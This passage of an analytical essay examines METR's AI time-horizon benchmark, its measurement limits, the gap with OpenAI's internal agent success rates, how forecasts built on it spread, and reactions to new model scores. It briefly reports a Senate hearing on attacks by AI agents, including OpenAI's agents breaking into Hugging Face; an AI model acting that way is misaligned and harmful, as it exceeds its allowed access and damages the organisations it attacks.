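Some tasks *above* the horizon are also worth delegating. If a programmer can check a solution in a minute with an automatic test, a model that succeeds one time in five may be worth using. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, goes further and argues that any success rate above zero would be transformative for a goal such as making scientific breakthroughs. The decision depends on how much harm a failure would do and how easily someone can detect it,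 which the chart does not show.

### Twice the horizon and twice the automation

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says METR found that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR measured a doubling in the length of tasks that models complete half the time (their time horizon). If the horizon of Opus 4.5 doubled and the slope of its curve stayed the same, its success rate on one-hour tasks would rise from 71% to 79%. Its failure rate would fall from 29% to 21%, which is a useful improvement but less than a halving.

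Fewer failures may not save human time in the same proportion. Kwa argues that a model with twice the horizon might need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes longer. If a project that used to need twenty interventions of ten minutes each now needs ten of twenty minutes, the person overseeing it has saved no time. To convert horizons into a speedup, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing the rest themselves. Kwa says this would take much richer data, such as screen recordings.

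Lewis doubts that scores can support statements like "twice as good". He thinks benchmarks can usually rank models but cannot show how far apart they are, since a small step in score may be a large step in real ability, or the reverse. METR's unit is less arbitrary than most, because an hour of human work means something outside the test. But how long a task takes a person doesn't show how much the finished task is worth, or what it costs to have a model do it.

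METR has tried to account for cost with a second measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which spending on a person or a model yields the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to make the training 1% faster. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimised version. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR's estimates of the expenditure horizon ranged from $0 to $3,300, and with larger budgets a person was better value. These amounts are rough because METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

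### A month on the chart and a month in a job

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online guide, repeats the claim that the horizon "directly measures" the change from AI as an assistant to AI as an autonomous worker. If it did, a model with a one-month horizon could replace a month of an employee's work. The guide also mentions the main objection, which is that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most month-long projects require people to work together.

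Kwa says that METR has no tasks in which the model goes back and forth with a human, so a three-year horizon would not mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project, either with the usual feedback from a manager or with none. Lee adds that at work it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good.

METR's one-month time horizon also refers to work that would take a newcomer a month, which METR counts as 167 working hours. If METR's regular staff remained 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors, they would do the same work in about 9 to 33 hours. The real difference over a month would probably be smaller, since a newcomer learns the project along the way. Still, anyone planning to replace an experienced employee should expect much less than a month's worth of that person's output.

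### Messy tasks

In the 2025 paper, Kwa, West and colleagues tried to measure how their tasks differ from ordinary work. They listed 16 properties that make a task "messy" and scored each of their longer tasks by how many it had. Some properties concern the circumstances, such as a situation that changes during the task, limited resources, mistakes that cannot be undone, or a need for real-time coordination. Others concern the goal, such as when nobody says how the result will be judged or the worker cannot check it.

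The tasks scored an average of 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After accounting for task length, models' success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness.

Witkin quotes METR's own account of these differences, including that few of its tasks punish mistakes and none involve other agents. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. The messiness scores support part of this conclusion, since models succeed less often on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. But Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. They could show this only for tasks with messiness scores up to 8, and much office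 work may score higher.

### Designing tests and judging philosophy

Newsroom America describes two of the judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in TH2. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Press accounts of the first task are hard to reconcile. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both of Newsroom America's statements could be true if a design can reach the bar without being good enough for METR to use, but neither article defines the bar. The accounts do support the narrower conclusion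 that the designs improved a good deal in a year, but that the best were still around the minimum acceptable standard while models were finishing checkable tasks that take people days.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long questioned how well benchmarks reflect real use, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. But the new tasks will not soon produce a second trend line. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Scoring such tasks takes expert time, and experts can disagree.

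### What agents achieve inside OpenAI

The best evidence on real work comes from AI companies, whose researchers give agents everyday tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents complete such tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

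Success depends heavily on the type of work, even within this one company. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two that iXBT reports from the same study.

| Type of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

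The last row is software engineering, which is supposed to be the models' strength. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives broader averages for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

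These success rates are far below what most readers of the chart would expect from a model with a horizon of about a week, yet the people who use the agents value them highly. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes another internal poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An agent that fails more than half of its three-hour tasks can still be very useful to someone who knows which tasks to give it and can recognise a bad result.

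The researchers still do most of the thinking about what to try. Infobae reports that those who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Staff who worked on later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

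### Is the chart wrong by a factor of 33?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the OpenAI data and similar data from Google to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly mislead readers about real work. He estimates a model's 80% horizon on METR's chart from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then compares it with the length of task that agents inside each company complete 80% of the time.

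When he matches the benchmark estimate to the models behind the company data, it is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's two main success rates lead to a similar estimate. If the success rate is 46% on a 2.8-hour task (the middle of the two-to-four-hour range on a log scale) and 35% on a 5.7-hour task, METR's type of curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. Naam's 12 minutes is therefore a reasonable estimate, although getting an 80% horizon from these two points alone requires extending the curve to tasks far shorter than either.

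The factor of 33 sounds larger than the difference a researcher would notice. Thirty-three times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours. A model with an 80% horizon of that length, and a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, would complete about 86% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that took around three hours, so they failed about four times as often as expected from the benchmarks. That is a serious shortfall for anyone relying on them. The factor is as large as 33 because the curve is so shallow that small changes in the success rate correspond to large changes in task length.

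Part of the remaining gap may come from differences in how METR and the companies count, and the largest difference could be whose hours they use. METR uses the time a task takes a newcomer, while OpenAI may have had its own researchers in mind when it estimated task times. If so, and if METR's ratio of 5 to 18 applies there, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes would take METR's testers between one hour and 3.6 hours. The factor of 33 would then shrink to somewhere between 2 and 7. This is only a rough indication, because the ratio comes from a small exercise on METR's own code. The conversion also doesn't help a manager who wants to know how much of an experienced researcher's work an agent can take over. For that purpose, Naam's lower figures are closer to the truth than METR's.

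Some real tasks are also impossible as stated, because the data may not exist or the idea may not work, whereas METR's suite is supposed to contain only tasks that someone could complete. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he answers, and their effect can be estimated. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, its agents would have succeeded at about 58% and 44% of the possible ones in the two ranges. A curve through those points has an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes instead of 16. That would reduce a 33-fold gap to about 12-fold, so even a large share of impossible tasks would leave most of the gap unexplained on a log scale.

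METR and OpenAI also judge success differently. METR's scoring program passes or fails the final result. OpenAI's figure is for tasks completed without human intervention, and a researcher may step in because the code works but is too untidy to keep, or because the agent misunderstood an unclear instruction. Both are real problems in the work that lower OpenAI's success rate, but a scoring program would not detect the first, and METR's carefully written tasks mostly avoid the second.

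The hardest problem in comparing success rates over time is that researchers choose which tasks to give agents. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what its staff delegate. Suppose that 30% of the tasks were monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and 70% were code for running models, with a 25% success rate. The overall rate would be 41%. If monitoring grew to 60% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 57% without any improvement in the agents. But people may also give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, and then the overall rate would understate the models' progress.

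Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks predict. The same rough calculation for March, using the success rates of 23% and 13%, gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes, which had risen only to 16 by October. But the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes over the same period, doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months but faster than the seven months on the original chart. Naam's conclusion about the pace therefore depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Neither calculation corrects for changes in the mix of tasks.

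Naam also addresses the objections that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert from and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in his comparison. He says he uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the writer Richard Hanania cites Naam's main chart against a critic who had argued from METR's trend and the ECI that very advanced AI is close. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, and people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

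## How did one curve become a forecast of transformation?

The researchers who drew METR's chart were the first to extend its line into the future. Kwa and colleagues ended their 2025 paper by estimating when a model would reach a 50% time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, on software tasks. Their central estimate was mid-2029. When they used only models from 2024 and 2025, half of the probability fell in late 2026 or 2027, though they had little confidence in a trend based on just seven models.

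The main estimate is easy to reproduce. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. A working month is 170 times as long, so reaching it would take 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at 207 days per doubling. Even large measurement errors would not change the date by much. If every horizon on the chart were ten times too long, the models would need another 3.3 doublings, which would add just under two years.

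Kwa and colleagues chose a month for two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that could outperform most experts who are given a month for a task would surpass people at founding startups, writing large applications and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month, so a model with that horizon might be able to learn a job as they do.

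The researchers note in a footnote that a one-month horizon on software tasks is not the same as Ngo's one-month AI, which would have to beat experts at every kind of work. They also say that their range of forecast dates leaves out most of their uncertainty, which is about whether the trend will change and whether it applies to real work. But they could not rule out that a model with a one-month horizon would transform society or cause catastrophic harm, even if it failed half the time.

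### How the forecast spread

METR published the result on 19 March 2025, and its announcement spread widely on Twitter. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Davis accuse METR of leaving the paper's careful qualifications out of its blog post and tweets. That is too harsh on the blog post, which warned that models could not reliably handle simple office work. But people who passed the forecast on often left such warnings out. In his essay for Second Thoughts, Steve Newman quotes a passage from the journal Nature that goes from month-long tasks in 2029 to starting companies and making discoveries without mentioning software engineering.

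The following month, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. According to Second Thoughts, the group expected the doubling time to fall far below METR's seven months, partly because AI tools would speed up AI research. Witkin quotes the group as later calling METR's benchmark the best one available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

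By July, a popular account had called the trend a "Moore's Law for AI agents" and recommended the chart to anyone suffering from "Exponential Slope Blindness" (quoted in Orban, 2025, *Jolting hypothesis confirmed*). Orban took the drop in doubling time from seven months to four as proof of his theory that AI progress keeps accelerating. A single drop can't establish that, because growth could continue at the new rate.

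On 14 January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published *2026: This is AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what a skilled person can, but Sequoia defines it as "the ability to figure things out" and says it has arrived. The firm calls the performance of AI agents the one exponential curve to bet on. Extending METR's seven-month doubling in task length, it predicts that by 2028 agents will reliably complete tasks that take an expert a day, by 2034 tasks that take a year, and by 2037 tasks that take a century.

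Sequoia was cautious in some respects. It started from about 30 minutes, which is close to Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, and used the slower of METR's growth rates. It also acknowledged that agents hallucinate and lose track of what they are doing. But getting from half an hour to a century of work takes between 18 and 19 doublings, and METR had observed only about 13 since 2019. Sequoia also applied the curve to work that METR never tested. Its main example is an agent that finds a candidate for a marketing-related job by judging people's conference talks and social media posts.

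The chart reached a much larger audience in February through an essay by the startup founder Matt Shumer. According to VibeCodeHQ, the essay received tens of millions of impressions within a day. In *Something Big Is Happening*, Shumer (2026) recounts describing a piece of software to an AI in plain English, leaving for hours and returning to find it finished. He also used METR's doubling time to show that the improvement was measurable. VibeCodeHQ's summary gives METR's finding as "AI task completion doubling every seven months," possibly speeding up to four, and omits the 50% success rate.

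Investment newsletters used the chart too. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* says that as AI learns to "stay on task" for longer, it can take over work from junior employees and eventually from whole teams working for years. This treats the horizon as how long an AI can run and assumes that the trend on METR's tasks applies to jobs in general.

Kevin Roose's New York Times profile of April 2026, republished by The Indian Express, included more of the caveats than most coverage. Roose explained that the chart covers only programming and AI research, and that it does not measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely an AI takeover is. He quoted Witkin's criticism and described a METR trial in which programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools while believing they were 20% faster. METR later estimated that the tools had begun to save time. But Roose also wrote that models complete the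 tasks "reliably", although the chart shows a 50% success rate.

Roose's line about the stock market is harder to assess. He presents it as a slight exaggeration and says companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips partly in the hope of keeping the curve rising. Those companies also had customers to serve and rivals to beat, so we can't tell how much less they would have spent without the chart.

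There is much less evidence that the chart has influenced legislators. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified on 30 September at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). His invitation suggests that senators valued METR's expertise, but it doesn't show that they relied on the time-horizon trend.

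### Why this chart spread

The time horizon is expressed in working time, which everyone already understands. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what other models score, but anyone can picture a week of work. People can also extend the line to a month or a year and imagine a model that works like an employee, while nobody knows what an index score of 200 would look like.

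The chart's shape also helped. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Roose that her team had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line." Tests that saturate produce only a series of short curves, but METR's line covers everything from GPT-2 onwards, and readers can make a forecast simply by extending it. AI companies release new models every few months, so there was regularly a new point to discuss. Understanding AI says the point for Claude Opus 4.6 in particular created an impression of accelerating progress, despite its very wide confidence interval.

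Roose describes optimists citing the chart as evidence that AGI is close and people worried about AI safety citing it as evidence of approaching disaster. Witkin quotes Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, as saying that the benchmark was many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. Thompson (2026) argues in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme. That fits the chart's history, in which the doubling time spread much more widely than the success rate or the list of tasks.

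### The argument behind the forecasts

Most of these forecasts depend on the same argument, though few people spell it out:

1. The time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019.
2. It will keep growing at a similar pace, or faster, for several more years.
3. A model with a certain horizon, often a month, will be able to do the work of a skilled employee or an AI researcher.
4. Once such models exist, they will quickly transform AI research or the economy.

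The conclusion depends on all four premises, so it can't be more certain than the weakest of them. Kwa defends the measured trend and the simple extrapolation to a month-long horizon in about 2030. But in his January note for METR, he calls it "fraught" to speculate about the effects of a horizon of months or years. His support for the forecast therefore doesn't extend to the conclusion that Sequoia drew from it.

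### Will the line keep going?

The past trend is the best-supported part of the argument. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a separate test built from real problems in public software projects, and again found exponential growth. The doubling time was only about 70 days, though they suspected that the human time estimates for the easiest problems were too low, which would exaggerate the pace. In July 2025, METR reported similar rates of improvement on nine other benchmarks. But all this evidence comes from benchmarks, which share the weaknesses Witkin describes.

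Sydney Von Arx, one of the paper's researchers, thinks people read too much into the graph but still expects the trend to hold. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, makes the fullest case for this. He argues that we can check whether the trend's causes will last. Companies plan to keep increasing their spending on computing power and research until at least 2028. He expects that money to produce models that see and plan better, and more reliable software for running them as agents. Agents already in use will also generate data for training the next ones.

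Todd also points out that requiring more reliable work or setting messier tasks lowers the horizon but does not much change how fast it grows. If so, evidence that models are worse at real work shows only that the same progress will arrive some years later. He concludes that nobody should "bet against straight lines on a graph." His argument is the strongest reason to take the extrapolation seriously, because a trend that has lasted six years, through several changes in how companies build models, deserves more weight than a hunch that it must soon stop.

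Todd also explains what could stop it. Reinforcement learning might work well on one-hour tasks but poorly on one-month tasks, because success is harder to check on long, messy projects. He also expects growth in computing power to slow after about 2030 if AI cannot do AI research by then. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted an earlier return to a slower pace, in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of companies' computing budgets. METR's November estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months, shows no clear sign of that yet.

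AI may also improve at different rates on different kinds of work. Newman compares this with manufacturing, where costs fall as production grows but fall faster for solar panels than for wind turbines. He quotes Kwa's April 2025 guess that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks and every seven months on realistic ones. If Kwa was right, the gap between the chart and ordinary work would grow, and Todd's fixed delay would be too optimistic.

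These disagreements have a limited effect on the forecast date for a one-month time horizon on software tasks. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts that date at the end of 2027 if the recent growth rate holds and the end of 2029 if the long-run rate does, though it jokingly calls the exercise irresponsible. The two rates differ by almost a factor of two, but the dates are only two years apart.

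### How one number moves the forecast by 22 years

Forecasts of more advanced AI are far less stable. The AI Futures Project's model estimates the arrival date of the first "automated coder", an AI that could take over all the programming at an AI company. One of the model's inputs is how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. Kwa reports that changing this input alone can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

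A simplified version shows how this happens. Suppose the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it. The time for n doublings is then

T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

or simply n × T if r is 1. The table starts from a five-hour horizon and a first doubling of four months. Five doublings lead to 160 hours, which is nearly a working month, and fifteen lead to about 80 years of work.

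| Each doubling takes | Time to reach a month | Time to reach 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 13 months | 19 months |
| 10% less time | 16 months | 32 months |
| The same time | 20 months | 60 months |
| 10% more time | 24 months | 127 months |

The choice hardly matters for a one-month horizon, which is reached within one to two years in every row. For the longer horizon, the time ranges from under two years to more than ten. If someone thinks an automated coder needs a horizon far beyond a month, their forecast therefore depends mostly on r. The chart provides very little information about r, since Moss could not tell from its points whether growth was speeding up.

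There is a serious argument that r will fall below 1. An AI that could do everything people do, at any length, would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, but with r at 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and infinitely many of them fit into 40 months. Todd makes a similar point by asking what extra skill a model would need to go from multi-month tasks to multi-year ones.

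But this argument only shows that growth must speed up at some point if such an AI ever arrives. The arrival date depends on when growth speeds up and by how much. In the comments under METR's announcement on the Alignment Forum, one of the paper's researchers said the team had left accelerating growth out of the forecast because it was too speculative, and that choosing between a speedup of 10% and 20% per doubling would rely heavily on prior beliefs. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expects acceleration to make a big difference eventually, but probably not before models reach an 80% horizon of one month.

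### What would a month-long horizon mean?

The third premise is that a time horizon measures a level of ability. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* reports that METR has suggested thresholds of tens of hours for automating much of AI research and one month for catastrophic harm. The post questions whether the horizon measures anything coherent, and whether the longest task a person completes half the time would usefully describe how capable people differ from less capable ones.

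Newman tried to convert METR's one-month forecast into something closer to replacing an experienced programmer. An experienced person might work ten times as fast as METR's newcomers, and requiring an 80% success rate cuts the horizon by a factor of five. Together, these make the required horizon 50 times as long, which adds 5.6 doublings, or more than three years at the original pace. He added more years for messy tasks and for work outside software. A commenter on LessWrong, where the essay is titled *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, objected that experience speeds up a month-long project much less, perhaps by a factor of two to four. With a factor of three, the delay falls to a little over two years.

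Newman drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2025 paper to the popular one. If models would need about five years to complete even half of a set of tidy, month-long software tasks, then some forecasters' predictions of AGI within two or three years looked much too early. He had planned to conclude that AGI almost certainly could not arrive within five years. Then o3 scored above the trend line, and he accepted that the faster trend could lead to month-long software tasks by 2027.

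A separate comment under *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argued that Newman still underrated the evidence. If a reader would have expected AGI later after seeing a forecast that AI was 20 years from doing month-long tasks, then the paper's forecast of five years must make that reader expect AGI somewhat sooner. This is correct and compatible with Newman's view, because the 2025 chart could make AGI seem less likely in 2027 and more likely in the 2030s, depending on what the reader believed beforehand.

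### From capable models to a transformed economy

Todd's case for the last premise centres on AI research. He thinks the field's productivity could more than double if every researcher had ten digital engineers able to complete multi-week projects. Faster research would produce better digital engineers, which would speed up research again. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, is why forecasters care so much about a benchmark of software and AI research tasks. The chart's narrow focus matters less to them because AI research is the one field that could speed up progress in all the others.

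The loop could still be weaker than Todd suggests, since somebody has to decide what to investigate. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to train models for, because it takes so long to find out whether the choice was good. Todd himself describes a possible future in which models complete half of well-defined month-long tasks by 2030 but human leaders remain the bottleneck.

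Time horizons have now reached the tens of hours that METR once associated with automating much of AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one, with people still in control of the research. If that estimate is right, models at this threshold have greatly sped up research without taking it over. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that a naive extrapolation from the same finding puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This extrapolation repeats the argument made from the time-horizon chart with a different measure, and it needs the same assumptions about what happens next.

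METR's researchers were more cautious than many of the people who cite them. When Roose asked them in spring 2026 how likely an "intelligence explosion", a runaway version of this loop, was to begin that year, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. Those odds are alarming for an event of that size, but the researchers all thought it unlikely.

### A Moore's law for AI?

Roose, like many others, compares METR's chart with Moore's law. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue. The Indian Express says the law held for more than 50 years, although Moore changed the doubling time to two years in 1975. The trend lasted partly because the industry planned around it. Chipmakers drew up shared roadmaps so that their suppliers of machines and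 materials would know what to have ready and when.

The evidence that this has happened with the time horizon is weak. Roose writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's scores, which shows that they care about the result. *How to game the METR plot* notes that a company could raise its score by training on cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, which made up most of the few tasks in the range that mattered for the leading models in 2025. OpenAI says that it trains its coding models for these skills. But the post does not accuse any company of doing so to raise its score, and adds that companies probably have other reasons to train for them. Customers pay for models that are good at programming.

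If companies did start to aim for a longer time horizon, the results could be quite different from those of Moore's law. A chipmaker that meets its target for the number of components has made a denser chip, but an AI company could meet a time-horizon target by training on the kinds of task in METR's suite, and its model might be no better at anything else.

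## How have researchers and laboratory staff reacted to sudden jumps?

Forecasters and laboratory staff watch METR's chart closely, and a few new points have drawn strong public reactions. The best-documented cases are GPT-5 in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. With GPT-5, people reacted because a jump they had expected did not happen.

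### GPT-5 and the missing jump

METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a confidence interval from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours. This beat Grok 4's previous record of 1 hour 50 minutes, but some people had considered a much larger jump possible. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had thought that heavy spending on reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by then.

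When it didn't, he lowered his probability that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. In his post for Redwood Research, he wrote that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and that he expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. If that pace lasted, models would reach an 80% horizon of one month in about four years. He then allowed roughly two more years before AI could take over research engineering, and between three and eighteen months for the rest of AI research.

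A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was making too much of one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run. Greenblatt replied (Redwood Research, 2025) that GPT-5 did not account for most of his revision, and that its release just prompted him to write up the year's evidence. That makes the revision easier to defend, because a year of progress without a very large jump is better evidence than one disappointing data point.

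Others were quicker to draw conclusions. In the LessWrong thread where tdko relayed METR's figures, one user called GPT-5's 25-minute 80% horizon strong evidence against the accelerating curve published with *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, agreed that progress was slower than in the scenario. But he explained that the curve was a simplified version of the group's model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full model's central path to very capable AI in 2027. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, subtitled "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people", saw the model as one of a series of steady, incremental updates.

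In October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1 hour 53 minutes, slightly below GPT-5. Another user in the thread, Cole Wyeth, took this as support for his prediction that growth would soon level off. He wrote that the faster exponential some people expected had not held up, but added that he might be proven wrong very soon. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.5 two months later.

In January 2026, METR used the TH1.1 suite to re-estimate GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, 55% higher than its earlier estimate, with an interval from 117 to 480 minutes. The top of that interval is the eight hours that Greenblatt had been looking for. OpenAI released the model 113 days after o3. The original suite's estimates for the two models imply a doubling time of about 200 days, in line with the old trend, while the new suite's estimates imply about 137 days.

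Greenblatt's expected pace was also too slow, at least over the following nine months. Doubling every 170 days would have put the best model at 7 to 11 hours by May 2026, depending on the starting estimate for GPT-5. METR reported at least 16 hours for Mythos that month.

### Claude Opus 4.5: "mom come pick me up i'm scared"

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An Anthropic safety researcher posted in response that he would change the direction of his research. A colleague wrote "mom come pick me up i'm scared."

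According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR said that the upper limit of more than 20 hours was probably noise caused by limited test data. The Decoder also pointed out that the model's 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as that of older models, so the 80% chart showed no jump.

The two posts are hard to interpret. The joke is a stock internet phrase for feeling out of one's depth, and its author may have been entirely serious or barely serious. The other post at least announces a decision, but people do not always do what they announce. Anthropic's employees could also have used Opus 4.5 at work before METR measured it, so the researcher may already have found it surprisingly capable, and METR's figure may only have confirmed his view.

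The result also prompted an unusual criticism of METR's method. METR uses the same 50% threshold for every model, but people fail at long tasks too, so a model's horizon could instead be defined as the task length at which its success rate falls to the human level. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that applying this definition to Opus 4.5, with METR's existing human data, gives the figure in the title, or about 840,000 years. The horizon drops to 35.9 minutes if people with better incentives would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks.

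The post concludes that Claude had caught up with METR's human testers, who had weak incentives, but not necessarily with well-motivated engineers. The result is useless as a measure of the model because one assumption changes it twelve-billion-fold, but it does show that comparing models directly with people requires much better human data. This problem affects METR's own horizon much less, because that measure does not use the testers' failure rate.

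In January, METR used a larger task suite to re-estimate Opus 4.5's time horizon. The new estimate was 320 minutes, close to the first, and the top of the interval fell from about 21 hours to 12. GPT-5's estimate rose much more, so the ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to GPT-5's fell from 2.1 to 1.5. The researcher who changed direction had reacted to a fairly accurate figure for Opus 4.5, but anyone alarmed by the size of the jump had reacted partly to an underestimate of GPT-5's horizon.

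### Claude Opus 4.6 and "extremely noisy"

Two months later, METR published an even larger figure, its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. AIgazine, a trade site, gives it as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The site says the wide interval reflects how much sustained AI work varies with the complexity of the task. This is a misreading, because the interval describes METR's uncertainty about the model's horizon. With more long tasks in the suite, the interval would have been narrower for the same model.

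METR's staff urged people on Twitter not to treat the result as definitive. David Rein, quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Joel Becker told Lee in an interview that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

The estimate fell to 12 hours in March, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, after METR fixed its curve-fitting mistake. In the same month, Alexander Barry's post for METR (2026) showed that it would be about 7 hours without the public tasks. Both figures are within the original interval, so Rein's warning was accurate.

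Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, accepted all of this but still raised her forecast substantially. On 14 January, she had predicted that the best model would have a 50% horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Extending the long-run trend from Opus 4.5 gave her a little under 20 hours, and she added some for the chance that growth had sped up. Within weeks of the Opus 4.6 result, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that this forecast already seemed much too conservative, and her new guess was more than 100 hours.

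She said that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally and based her revision on other evidence. METR's suite included 19 software engineering tasks that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside the suite, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game to a new platform, projects that would each take a person weeks or months. The instructions were unusually precise and the results were imperfect, but the results were still better than people would have expected from the agents' measured horizons.

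Simple arithmetic can test whether the noise undermines Cotra's revision. The table starts from three possible horizons for Opus 4.6 and projects each to the end of the year, about eleven months after the model's release, at both the long-run pace and a faster one close to recent estimates.

| True horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 16 hours | 36 hours |
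| 7.2 hours (private tasks only) | 21 hours | 48 hours |
| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | 36 hours | 81 hours |

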